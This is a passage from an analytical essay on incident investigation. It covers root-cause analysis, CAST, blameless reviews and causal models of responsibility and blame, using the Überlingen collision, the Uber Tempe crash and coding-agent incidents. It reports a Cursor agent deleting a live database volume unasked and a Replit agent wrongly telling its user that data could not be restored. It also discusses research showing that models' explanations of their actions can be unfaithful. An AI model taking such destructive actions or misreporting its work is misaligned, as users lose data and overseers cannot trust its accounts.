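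For deciding what to repair, at least, one can compare the two PocketOS chains without deciding who deserves blame. Eleven days before PocketOS lost its data, another Railway customer deleted the wrong volume through the same API request. The customer's post, antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*, describes this as the customer's own mistake and does not mention an agent. Locking up tokens would not have helped there, but a 48-hour delay would have helped in both cases. (A Railway employee told this customer that the deletion was permanent, which is hard to square with the separate disaster copies that Abdelwahab later described.)

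### What the critics object to

Alan Card's *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) argues that health care should abandon the method. Each "why" prompts one answer, so the investigator follows a single path and discards the rest. Five is also an arbitrary place to stop, and the deepest answer may not be the most useful. Railway's delay addresses the second "why" in its chain, and it protects customers even if no one answers the fifth.

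Drawing a branching tree instead of a chain would answer part of this criticism. But the physician Richard Cook, in *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998), objects to the idea of a root. Complex systems have many defences, so a disaster requires several faults together, none sufficient alone. Cook thinks that naming one as the root reflects a social need to blame something specific rather than a technical understanding of failure. The PocketOS incident fits his description well, since any one of a narrower token, a delayed deletion or a question from the agent would have prevented the loss.

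Even honest investigators can skew the search before they ask a question. *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (Lundberg, Rollenhagen and Hollnagel, 2009) examined eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators. Every manual rests on some model of how accidents happen, which steers investigators towards certain kinds of cause. A cloud company's reviewers, trained to check permissions, are likely to find a permissions problem. A founder who has paid for the most expensive model and set written safety rules is likely to find that the vendors broke their promises.

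*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr and colleagues, 2017) reports that health care reviews often look at one incident in one organisation, are swayed by internal politics and produce weak remedies. Reviews of incidents involving coding agents could easily have the same problems. Reviewers inside PocketOS would have had little reason to know about the other Railway customer, although that customer's case is the best evidence on where to make the repair.

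Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, offers a replacement called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). She treats an accident as a failure of control rather than the end of a chain of events. Investigators first define the loss and the system's boundaries, and describe the events without judging anyone. They then map who or what was supposed to keep the system safe, including managers and regulators. For each of these controllers, they ask what it was responsible for, what it did, how it understood the situation, and why its action made sense at the time. Next they look for system-wide problems, such as poor communication or gradual change, and only then make recommendations.

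For PocketOS, this analysis would reveal several mistaken assumptions about the same system. Crane thought the token was for domains. Railway had designed its API as though whoever sent a request understood what it would delete. In its written explanation, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Each assumption would need a different correction, and reviewers would not have to choose one as the root cause.

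CAST takes longer, though, and works best when everyone involved cooperates. In this case that would mean PocketOS, Railway, Cursor and Anthropic, and Crane's side has already consulted a lawyer. Investigators using CAST also still need a stop rule, because they have to decide where the system's boundary lies.

### The case for naming a cause

The strongest practical argument for root-cause analysis is that naming a cause gets something fixed. A review that lists thirty contributing factors can leave people agreeing that the system is complicated without making anyone responsible for changing it. After Masad named the shared database as a cause, Replit began separating databases over a weekend. Railway named instant deletion as a cause and removed it within days. These cases support the argument only partly, because both companies were also under heavy public pressure.

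Defenders can add that root-cause analysis never required a single cause. The US National Patient Safety Foundation's *RCA²* (2015) kept the method but put more weight on the actions that follow it. It ranks remedies higher the less they depend on people remembering to be careful, so physical changes and designs that make an error impossible rank above training, warnings and double checks. Replit's separate databases would rank high, and Amazon's peer review would rank low because a reviewer can approve a change without reading it, as the engineer did in the invented database case.

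England's health service has moved further from root-cause analysis, which its 2015 Serious Incident Framework called for after serious incidents. In August 2022 NHS England replaced that framework with the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework, which it expected most organisations to adopt by autumn 2023. Organisations no longer have to investigate every incident above a set threshold in the same way. They plan where an investigation would teach them most, use shorter reviews elsewhere, and look at how staff, tasks, equipment and surroundings interact. This addresses the complaint about shallow reviews carried out in bulk. It also lets each organisation apply a stop rule before an inquiry begins, because it has more freedom to choose which incidents to leave uninvestigated.

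### Blameless reviews and the agent's apology

Software teams usually hold blameless post-mortems instead of searching for culprits. John Allspaw described the practice at the online marketplace Etsy in *Blameless PostMortems and a Just Culture* (2012). Engineers who contributed to an incident explain in detail, without fear of punishment, what they did and when, what they saw, and what they expected and assumed. The team uses these accounts to work out why the actions seemed reasonable, and then assigns the repairs. Allspaw later recommended asking "how" instead of "why", because people asked "why" tend to justify what they did rather than describe it.

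Amazon has a long-standing internal process for blameless review, called Correction of Error, and The Decoder mentions an internal post-mortem on Kiro. A public statement of "user error" is much less blameless, and engineers who read it may reasonably wonder how candid to be in the next review. Concluding that "the agent went rogue" is no better, because it can end the inquiry just as early as "human error" does.

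The agent's own testimony is harder to handle. A post-mortem depends on participants explaining what they were thinking, and a coding agent will readily give an explanation. According to Tom's Hardware, Replit's agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked, rated the damage at 95 out of 100. Crane presented the Cursor agent's reply to him as a written confession. Futurism warned that Crane's account depends heavily on the AI's diagnosis of itself and so is not wholly reliable.

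Such explanations are weak evidence because a language model asked why it did something writes a plausible answer from its training and the conversation so far. Its account of what it did can be accurate, since it may have access to the record of its commands, and investigators can check that account against the log. They can't check its account of why in the same way. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) rearranged the answer options in example questions so that the right answer was always "(A)". This made models more likely to answer "(A)" on new questions, yet their written explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Models have improved a great deal since then, but a fluent explanation is still not a record of the process that led to an action.

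An accusing question may also lead an agent to confess. The Cursor agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given, and it quoted a rule against destructive commands in git, a tool for managing versions of code. A request to Railway's API is not a git command, so the agent arguably confessed to breaking a rule that did not cover its action. The deletion was still plainly wrong, since nobody had asked for it.

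Replit's agent made an error that was easier to check when it told Lemkin the database could not be restored. He then restored it. SaaStr calls this deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on restoring data, so ignorance would explain the false statement equally well. Replit has since given the agent that access. The public documentation quoted by The Stack already said that a rollback covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune he would have challenged the agent's claim if he had known what he knows now.

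### The records a review needs

Better evidence has to come from records. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan sort the causes of agent incidents into features of the system, such as its training; the context, such as hidden instructions in a web page; and the agent's own errors, such as misunderstanding a request. They want investigators to be able to tell these causes apart using activity logs, system documentation, some access to the system, and information about the tools the agent used.

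At PocketOS, the logs would show whether the agent received a warning that the volume held live data. Cursor's documentation and system instructions would show which of its guardrails were supposed to apply, and Railway's records would show what the token permitted and how the API handled the request. In the Replit case, the decisive fact was that the platform used a shared database, and Lemkin could have read his whole chat with the agent without learning this. Because several companies hold these records, someone has to request them before they expire.

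Records will matter more as agents begin to handle incidents themselves. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects some teams to put agents in charge of the first response to a failure. He worries that the agents' repairs could make things worse before a person joins in, and that the person would then have to understand the original fault and the failed repairs together. To separate the two, a review would need timestamps and a record of the system's state before each repair.

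### How far back should the chain run?

A run of failures in November 2026 is a good test case. Microsoft's email service failed on a Thursday, and the next day the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted flights across the United States. On the following Monday and Tuesday, large banks, United Airlines, Apple and a classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) had trouble. Kuo (2026), in *Patch Me If You Can*, lists the unremarkable official explanations, including a network upgrade, a router and a software release.

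A more dramatic explanation soon followed, which was that AI models were finding security flaws so fast that companies were rushing out software patches, some of which broke things. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Fortune that botched patches were linked to the bank and NSA outages (Forlini, 2026, *'A failure of implementation'*). Microsoft fixed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026). Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors for this work on top of 3,000 of its own staff.

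Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the* (2026) disputes the widely repeated claim that bank chiefs and the NSA told Congress that AI patches had caused the outages. It found that the claim rested on three anonymous sources and that explanations from the FAA, JPMorgan and the NSA contradicted it. The patch theory is therefore plausible for some of the outages but unproven for the week as a whole. A review should establish the first causal link for each outage separately before looking for a shared cause.

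Suppose a hurried patch did bring down a bank's systems. A review could trace the outage from the patch to the shortage of testing, the flood of fixes, the AI models that found the flaws, and the old software that contained them. *Banks and the NSA Admit That Yes, It Was AI* (Tangermann, 2026) attributes the outages to AI in its headline. AI may be a but-for cause, since there would have been no rush without the discovery, but the flaw would still have been there for an attacker to find. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compares the outages to closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than a collapse. On that view, the discovery contributed to the outage and may also have prevented something worse.

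A sensible rule would be to keep tracing causes as long as there is evidence for the next one and the review's readers can do something about it. How far back a review should go therefore depends on who reads it. A bank can test patches on a few machines first, keep a quick way to reverse them, and rank flaws by urgency. It cannot slow the discovery of flaws, so its own review has little reason to go back that far. A review for Congress can go further, to how quickly those who find flaws disclose them and who pays to replace the ageing systems that Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle with.

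A link in the causal chain can be worth repairing even if nobody behaved badly there, so blame needs a different limit. Forlini asks whether the AI tools overstated the importance of flaws or recommended too many changes at once, and whether managers rushed staff. An engineer who had an hour to test a bad patch that a tool had marked urgent, and then approved it, deserves much less blame than one who had a week and skipped the test.

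## The Überlingen mid-air collision, and degrees of responsibility

Reviewers who use just culture or root-cause analysis still have to judge how much each factor mattered. Some computer scientists have proposed calculating this from a causal model, and the Überlingen collision is a good test of their method.

### The last few minutes

On the night of 1 July 2002 a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo plane collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Tupolev was carrying 60 passengers, most of them children, from Moscow to Barcelona. All 71 people on the two aircraft died. The fullest account is *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident bureau.

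Swiss controllers in Zurich handled that part of German airspace, and two of them were on the night shift. At about 21:15 UTC one went to rest, as controllers had done on quiet nights for years with their managers' knowledge. The other, Peter Nielsen, had to cover two workstations with separate screens and radio frequencies.

Technicians working on the control systems had also put the radar into a fallback mode that lacked a visual conflict alert, which would have warned Nielsen about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not realise the alert was missing. The technicians had also switched off the direct telephone lines to neighbouring control centres. When a delayed Airbus needed guiding into Friedrichshafen, Nielsen kept trying to phone the airport on a faulty backup telephone system. Meanwhile, the Tupolev and the Boeing were converging at 36,000 feet. A controller in Karlsruhe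 saw the danger, and his centre tried eleven times to ring Zurich without getting through.

Nielsen had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend if the aircraft were to stay properly separated. He told it to descend at 21:34:49, 43 seconds before the collision. Seven seconds after his instruction, the collision-avoidance systems on both aircraft, known as TCAS, issued their own orders. TCAS works independently of ground controllers and gives the two aircraft opposite orders, so it told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

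The Boeing's crew descended. The Tupolev's crew had already started descending on Nielsen's instruction and continued. A pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out twice that the system said to climb, but the captain replied that the controller was guiding them down. Nielsen repeated his instruction, told the crew that the other aircraft was on their right when it was on their left, and turned his attention back to the Airbus. He did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet.

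The BFU named two immediate causes. Air traffic control noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the TCAS order. It also named two systemic causes. The international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and managers had tolerated controllers working alone at night. The Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order but also described air traffic control as the basic system for avoiding collisions. The BFU concluded that the Boeing's crew had "reacted correctly".

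In 2004 a man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed Nielsen. Three years later a Swiss court convicted four employees of Skyguide, the air traffic control company, of negligent homicide. *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* (Swissinfo, 2007) reports that the court gave three managers suspended 12-month sentences, fined a maintenance project leader, and acquitted four others. Nobody appealed, according to *The Überlingen Case* (Starrantino and Finocchiaro, 2012). A German court had already held the German state responsible because Germany had never validly transferred control of the airspace to Switzerland (DW, *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision*, 2006).

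### The collision as a set of equations

A structural causal model consists of variables and equations. Each equation determines the value of one variable from the values of others, so one can change a value and compute what would have followed. In the deliberately small model of the collision below, every variable is either 1 or 0, and all of them were 1 on the night.

| Symbol | If it is 1 | If it is 0 | Equation |
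|---|---|---|---|
| M | Managers tolerate lone working at night | Managers keep a second controller at the desk | M = 1 |
| L | The controller tells the Tupolev to descend too late | He tells it to descend in time | L = M |
| A | TCAS orders the Tupolev up and the Boeing down | TCAS issues no orders | A = L |
| T | The Tupolev descends in the last 43 seconds | It climbs, or is already flying safely below | T = L |
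| B | The Boeing descends | The Boeing stays at 36,000 feet | B = A |
| C | The aircraft collide | They pass safely | C = T × B |

Some background factors are taken as given in the model, such as the crossing courses, the maintenance work and each crew's way of responding to orders. Modellers call these exogenous, and the variables in the table endogenous.

To find what would have happened if the Boeing had not descended, we replace its equation with B = 0 and keep the others. The Tupolev still descends, so C = 1 × 0 = 0 and the aircraft miss. This is plausible, since the Boeing would have been about 1,100 feet above the point of collision. The aircraft also miss if only the Tupolev does not descend (T = 0). Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, support this by showing that the first TCAS orders would have kept the aircraft safely apart if both crews had followed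 them.

The equation L = M is the weakest because it assumes that a second controller would have noticed the conflict in time. The judge thought so, and said that "a simple ban on coffee breaks would have been enough", according to Reuters (2007). But the BFU thought that one controller could generally have handled the three aircraft safely, so something besides working alone must have made Nielsen late.

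### What counts as a cause, and how much

The but-for test works well on this model, but it fails when more contributing factors are present than the harm required. Chockler and Halpern illustrate this in *Responsibility and Blame* with an election won by 11 votes to 0. No single vote was necessary, so under the but-for test, nobody's vote caused the victory.

They build on a definition of actual cause that Halpern developed with Judea Pearl. In plain terms, a factor is an actual cause of an outcome if it meets three conditions:

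1. The factor and the outcome both occurred.
2. The outcome depends on the factor, either as things stood or after some change to other factors. The change may only reveal a dependence that something else was hiding.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous.

If five of the other voters in the election had chosen the opponent, the result would have been 6–5, and any one of the remaining six votes would have decided it. Each of the 11 votes is therefore an actual cause. The legal scholar Richard Wright's NESS test gives a similar answer. It counts a factor as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the result, and each vote belongs to a set of six that would have been enough. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) compares this test with Halpern's own definition.

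Chockler and Halpern then turn the number of changes into a score. The degree of responsibility is 1/(k+1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on the factor. For each voter in the 11–0 election, k is 5, so the score is 1/6. In a 6–5 election, k is 0 for each vote for the winner, so each scores 1. Votes for the loser score 0 because they did not cause the victory.

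At Überlingen, changing any one of M, L, A, T or B alone would have prevented the collision, so all five score 1. The managers' tolerance of lone working scores the same as the Tupolev crew's decision to descend against TCAS. The Boeing crew's descent also scores 1, although they did everything right. Even the TCAS orders score 1, because without them the Boeing would have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below.

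This correctly describes causal contribution. A score of 1 means that the collision would not have happened without the factor, and the Boeing's descent was as necessary as any other factor. The score is unfair only if a reader takes it as a judgment of the crew.

Courts do recognise one feature of the score, that a necessary omission keeps its full score no matter how many other people could also have prevented the harm. The Überlingen judge told the managers that none of them could be excused on the grounds that someone else might have prevented the disaster, as The Irish Times reported in *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

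### Blame depends on what people believed

To measure blame, Chockler and Halpern add what a person believed before acting. They take every situation the person considered possible, work out how responsible the act would be for the harm in each, and average the results according to how likely the person thought each situation was:

blame = Pr(s₁) × dr(s₁) + Pr(s₂) × dr(s₂) + …

Here s₁, s₂ and so on are the possible situations, Pr is the probability the person gave each one, and dr is the act's degree of responsibility in it. Their example is a firing squad of ten marksmen who all shoot, but only one has a live bullet. That marksman bears responsibility 1 for the death, and the others bear 0. But if each marksman thinks the live bullet is equally likely to be in any of the ten rifles, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

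Nobody knows what probabilities the crews at Überlingen had in mind, so these figures are invented. Suppose the Boeing's crew thought there was one chance in a thousand that the other aircraft would also descend. Their own descent would have responsibility 1 for a collision if it did, and responsibility 0 if it did not, since there would be no collision. Their degree of blame is therefore 0.001 × 1 + 0.999 × 0 = 0.001, although their responsibility is 1 because the other aircraft did descend.

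The Tupolev crew's blame is harder to score because it depends on which beliefs the reviewer uses. If the crew trusted the controller to see the whole situation and put the chance that the Boeing was descending at 5 per cent, their blame is 0.05. However, Chockler and Halpern also allow a reviewer to use the beliefs a person should have had, as with a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing its well-documented side effects. A crew who kept in mind that TCAS gives the two aircraft opposite orders would have expected the Boeing to descend. If they should have put the chance at 90 per cent, their blame rises to 0.9.

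Investigators and courts disagreed on this point. The BFU criticised the crew's decision because it ignored the order that the other aircraft had very likely received. Swiss criminal courts were more forgiving, and Spain's Supreme Court repeated their reasoning in *Sentencia 649/2014* (2015). The courts reasoned that Nielsen's instructions sounded well informed and that, when he mentioned traffic on the wrong side, the crew could reasonably think he meant another aircraft that their display did not show. The formula does not settle which beliefs a competent crew should have had, but its result depends heavily on those beliefs.

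It gives a stranger result for the managers. Suppose they thought that letting a controller work alone had a one-in-a-million chance of causing a collision on any given night. Their blame for that night would be 0.000001, a thousandth of the Boeing crew's. Even over a thousand nights, it would reach about 0.001, the same as the crew's, although a court convicted the managers and the crew did everything right.

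The formula goes wrong here because it doesn't account for what else people could have done. As far as the Boeing's crew could tell, descending was their safest option, while the managers could have reduced the risk by keeping a second controller at the desk. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that they leave out intentions and alternative actions, and that moral judgements seem to need both. Halpern later helped develop a measure that addresses this problem by comparing the probability of harm under each available action.

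### The same approval can score 1 or 1/2

Suppose the company in the invented database case had kept its rule that two engineers must approve every change, and both approved the deletion without reading the code. Each approval was necessary, so each engineer has responsibility 1. Now suppose one approval was enough, but both engineers approved. Each approval becomes necessary only if the other is removed, so k is 1 and each engineer scores 1/2. If ten engineers had approved when one approval was enough, each would score 1/10.

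The engineers were equally careless in every version, and only the rule changed. A manager who weakens the rule lowers the engineers' scores while making the company less safe. Anyone who used degrees of responsibility to set penalties would reward people for working under weak controls.

The measure is more useful for checking the controls. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to test fault tolerance, which is whether a system still works when part of it fails. Reviewers then score each person's responsibility for the good outcome instead of the harm, and a high score shows that the system has no backup if that person makes a mistake. Suppose both engineers refuse the deletion and the records survive. If the company requires two approvals, either refusal would have been enough, so each scores 1/2 and one engineer could wrongly approve the deletion without losing the records. If it requires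 only one approval, both refusals are necessary and each scores 1.

### From responsibility to shares

Degrees of responsibility need not add up to 1, so they are not percentages. The degrees for the winning votes total 6 in the 6–5 election and 11/6 in the 11–0 election, and those for the five factors at Überlingen total 5. An insurer or a court that has to divide a bill needs another method.

The usual tool is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory. A party's share is the harm it adds when it joins, averaged over every order in which the parties could join one at a time. If a deletion needs two approvals, the engineer who joins second adds all the harm. Each engineer is second in half of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/2. If one approval is enough, the engineer who joins first adds all the harm, and each share is again 1/2. The shares add up to the whole harm, but they no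 longer show whether the company had a backup.

A reviewer could treat the managers, the controller and the two crews as the four parties at Überlingen. All four were necessary, so each gets a quarter of the responsibility, including the Boeing's crew. The reviewer could also count the three convicted managers separately. According to Reuters, the judge said that each of them had the authority to ensure that two controllers were present, which makes each manager's inaction necessary too. Each of the six parties then gets a sixth, and management's total rises from a quarter to a half, although the facts of the accident are the same.

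Spanish courts divided the same accident in three different ways when families sued Honeywell and ACSS, the makers of the TCAS equipment:

- The trial court attributed 60 per cent to air traffic control, 20 per cent to the pilot and 20 per cent to the manufacturers.
- The appeal court held the manufacturers wholly liable.
- The Supreme Court considered air traffic control and the manufacturers equally responsible, because both should have prevented the collision, both failed, and either would have prevented it by working properly.

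The Supreme Court's argument is close to the Shapley calculation for two necessary parties. But the court left out the Tupolev's crew, whose descent was just as necessary, because it did not consider them at fault. The shares it assigned therefore combine causal contribution with blame. What each company paid also depended on which state's law applied. Under Arizona law, the court halved what ACSS owed, but New Jersey law did not let Honeywell pass any of its share to a party that was not in the case.

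*Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) applies the Shapley value to blame. It describes a lake with 100 fishermen, where the fish will die out if at least ten overfish. Each fisherman correctly expects at least ten others to overfish, so his own choice makes almost no difference. A measure based only on that choice would assign him almost no blame, even though the group wiped out the fish.

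Their solution is to first assess how far the group's members could have reduced the chance of harm by coordinating, and how hard that would have been. The group deserves a lot of blame if the fishermen could easily have agreed on a limit, but little if they shared no language and would have found it very hard to agree. They then use the Shapley value to divide the group's blame among its members. A crew that could not have lowered the risk, alone or with anyone else, would get no share.

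Friedenberg and Halpern argue for the Shapley value because it is the only division with certain desirable properties. In the standard version of this result, the shares add up to the whole, parties in the same position get the same share, a party that contributes nothing gets nothing, and the shares for two separate harms can be added together.

Their model gives each party one action, while AI agents usually take many. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2021), Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic study teams that act over many steps and find that the familiar methods each lack a desirable property. The Shapley value accounts for the whole loss, but it can give a party more blame for performing better. The Banzhaf index, which averages a party's contribution over possible groups instead of over the orders in which parties could join, can assign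 more total blame than the loss. The method they propose avoids both problems but leaves some of the loss unassigned.

The database case shows how an agent can do less damage but receive a larger share of the blame. Suppose 4,000 records are lost, and either a better proposal from the agent or a careful reading by the engineer would have saved them all. The Shapley value assigns 2,000 to each. Now suppose the agent deletes only 3,600 records, but in code so obscure that reading it would not have helped. The agent's share rises to 3,600 and the engineer's falls to zero. This is fair to the engineer, but a developer who cared only about the agent's share would prefer the agent that deleted more records.

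The problem with the Banzhaf index arises only when at least three people are involved. If any two of three reviewers could together have stopped the deletion, the index assigns each reviewer half of the loss, so their shares add up to one and a half times the actual loss.

### Models from team plans, and the cost of computing

Building a causal model by hand takes time, and the result is open to dispute. Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, show that one can be generated automatically from a written team plan. The plan lists the tasks, who does each one, what each requires and achieves, and which tasks must come before others. In their example, one worker lays cables for traffic signals and another surfaces the road above them. The conditions for each task and each worker's intention to carry it out become variables in the model.

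This helps separate people who failed to do a task from people who could not do it. The controllers in Karlsruhe did not warn Zurich, but they needed a working telephone line to do so. A model built from the plan would trace the missing warning to the line, and from there to whoever switched it off without telling the neighbouring centres.

Alechina and colleagues use Halpern's revised definition of actual cause, under which several omissions can together form one cause. If a plan needs two tasks and neither worker does theirs, the pair of omissions is the cause and each worker scores 1/2. If only one worker fails, that worker scores 1. Someone who neglects a task therefore scores lower when a colleague neglects one too, which is another reason not to treat the score as a measure of blame.

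The calculation can also be very slow, because finding k may require a computer to search through combinations of other changes, and 30 yes-or-no factors have more than a billion combinations. Chockler and Halpern prove that the general problem belongs to a class believed to be harder than the NP-complete problems, and no known method solves even those quickly in every case.

Team plans are easier to analyze because completing an extra task never makes the plan fail. A computer can therefore identify causes quickly, although computing degrees of responsibility and blame remains NP-complete. If there is also only one way to meet each task's requirements, it can compute responsibility quickly too. This approach suits a group of AI agents whose coordinator lists who was to do what. It suits the database deletion less well, because the agent did something harmful that the plan should never have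 included.

Speed is a minor concern in most incident reviews, because reviewers usually have a dozen factors rather than hundreds, and they can check whether one factor was necessary with a single change. They are more likely to have trouble deciding which factors to include.

### Who chooses the variables, and what is normal?

Chockler and Halpern concede that it may not be obvious which variables a model should include. In their example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's hits first and breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. If the model contains only the two throws and the broken bottle, both throws are causes and each has a degree of responsibility of 1/2. If it also includes which rock hit the bottle, Billy's throw is not a cause and its degree of responsibility is 0.

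Similarly, the written notice about the maintenance work in Zurich did not explain that the visual alert would be missing, and the controllers had not read it anyway. In a model with only these two facts, each scores 1/2 for Nielsen's ignorance of the missing alert, since either was enough to keep him uninformed. If the model also has a variable for whether an incomplete notice misled him, the gap in the notice scores 0, because he never read it. The BFU took the second view and concluded that the gap had no effect that night.

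The score depends just as much on the equations. The managers' tolerance of lone working scores 1 if lone working and the maintenance work were both needed to make Nielsen late, and 1/2 if either alone would have made him late. The scope of an investigation also affects which variables appear. A later re-analysis of the accident, *Final Report*, went beyond the BFU's scope and charted what had shaped the controller's dealings with the crews and neighbouring centres.

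Halpern answers that causation is always relative to a model, and that a model that omits an important distinction can be improved by adding variables. This is a reasonable defence of the definition. It also helps reviewers, because two people who disagree can find the equation they disagree about. But finding it does not settle who is right. In a dispute like the one between PocketOS and Railway, each company could build a model that favours its own side, just as each could choose its own chain of whys.

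Another objection is that the basic definition treats every alternative alike. The collision would not have happened if the Boeing's crew had ignored TCAS, but it seems odd to call their obedience a cause when crews are supposed to obey. Halpern's refined definition counts an alternative only if it is at least as normal, or typical, as what really happened. Ignoring a TCAS order is less normal than following one, so the Boeing's descent no longer counts as a cause and scores 0. The Tupolev's descent still counts, because climbing as TCAS ordered would have been more normal.

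"Normal" can mean what people usually do or what they are supposed to do. For years, one controller had worked alone on quiet nights. Judged by that habit, a second controller at the desk would have been unusual, and the managers' tolerance of lone working would not count as a cause. It does count if the test is the profession's standards. The judge said that staffing the centre with one controller at night "goes completely against air traffic security principles", according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007).

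The judge's standard is better for the managers' case, because otherwise an organisation could avoid being counted among the causes of an accident by breaking a rule often enough. The standard is harder to apply to the engineer who approved the deletion. If the company's written rule is to read every change, but its schedule leaves two minutes for each, an engineer who approves a change without reading it breaks the rule, but the company should have expected this. A reviewer who judges the engineer by the written rule should judge the schedule by it too.

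## The Uber test car in Tempe, and blame measured by probabilities

At Überlingen, every factor scored 1 because, in the model, it was certain what would have happened without each one. Reviewers are usually less certain. A later measure, which Halpern developed with the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner, uses probabilities instead. A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test case because the carmaker simulated what its own emergency braking would have done.

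### The last six seconds

At 9:58 pm on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a self-driving system that Uber was developing. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over if the system failed. The times below come from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

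| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | Vasquez looks down |
| 5.6 | The radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches several times between "other" and "vehicle" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, and soon predicts that it will travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | The system classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it |
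| 1.2 | The system classifies her as a bicycle directly in the car's path. It is too late to steer around her, and a one-second hold on braking begins |
| 1 | Vasquez looks up |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the system plans a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez starts to steer away |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded Herzberg's earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. It also could not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

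Uber had added the one-second hold because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The hold gave the software time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the hold began. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a crash after that second, Uber had designed the car to slow gently rather than brake hard to soften the impact.

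The Volvo had its own emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. It worked when a person drove the car, but Uber's design switched it off in self-driving mode. Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes had no way to prioritize competing commands from the two systems. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency, agreed with Volvo on which commands would take priority, and left Volvo's emergency braking on in self-driving mode.

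Uber had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one. Until the autumn of 2017, one operator watched the road and the other recorded anything unusual on a laptop. Uber then gave the recording job to the driver, who did it on a tablet, which let the company run more cars. Other companies, such as GM's Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Vasquez was looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. Streaming service records show that a television programme was playing on her account throughout the trip. Newsday (2023) reported that her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat and that she was reading work messages on another phone. She had told investigators that she was using the tablet, but its data showed no interaction. An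 attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to react, which the NTSB thought was probably enough to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

### One probable cause and one conviction

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone distracted her. It then listed contributing factors:

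- Uber assessed safety risks inadequately.
- Uber supervised its operators ineffectively.
- Uber did too little about automation complacency, which is people's tendency to stop checking a system that usually works.
- Herzberg, impaired by drugs, crossed outside a crosswalk.
- Arizona's transport department did not oversee the testing of automated vehicles sufficiently.

The NTSB attributed the first three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. In its report, it also criticised the decision to switch off Volvo's braking, but did not include that decision in the statement of causes.

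The accident-analysis site Visual Expert argues that this conclusion contradicts the NTSB's own analysis, which stressed how badly people supervise self-driving cars. The criticism has some force, because the report does not explain why the operator's failure is the probable cause while her employer's failures only contributed. A different stop rule could have reversed the order. But the investigators looked beyond the operator when they decided what should change. They made six recommendations to federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle administrators and Uber, and none was simply that operators should pay more attention.

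The criminal cases ended very differently for Uber and Vasquez. Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had run a safety campaign with Uber, so it passed the charging decision to Yavapai County to avoid a conflict of interest (Jones Day, 2019). In March 2019, the Yavapai County Attorney found "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation" (Polk, 2019). She gave no reasons in her letter, which she wrote eight months before the NTSB adopted its report. She recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

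Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation (NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023)). The conviction could be reclassified as a misdemeanor if she completes probation. Her lawyer told the judge that Uber should share the blame, and that with only one employee in the car a crash was "not a question of if but when". The prosecutor replied that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

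Uber had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. A company can deserve a lot of blame without having committed a crime, so Polk's decision does not show how much Uber deserved.

### Blame as a difference in probability

The 1/(k+1) measure of responsibility does little to help compare Uber with Vasquez. If either Volvo's braking alone or an attentive operator alone would have prevented the crash, then Uber's switching off the braking and Vasquez's looking away were both but-for causes, and both score 1.

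Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, compare what someone did with what they could have done instead:

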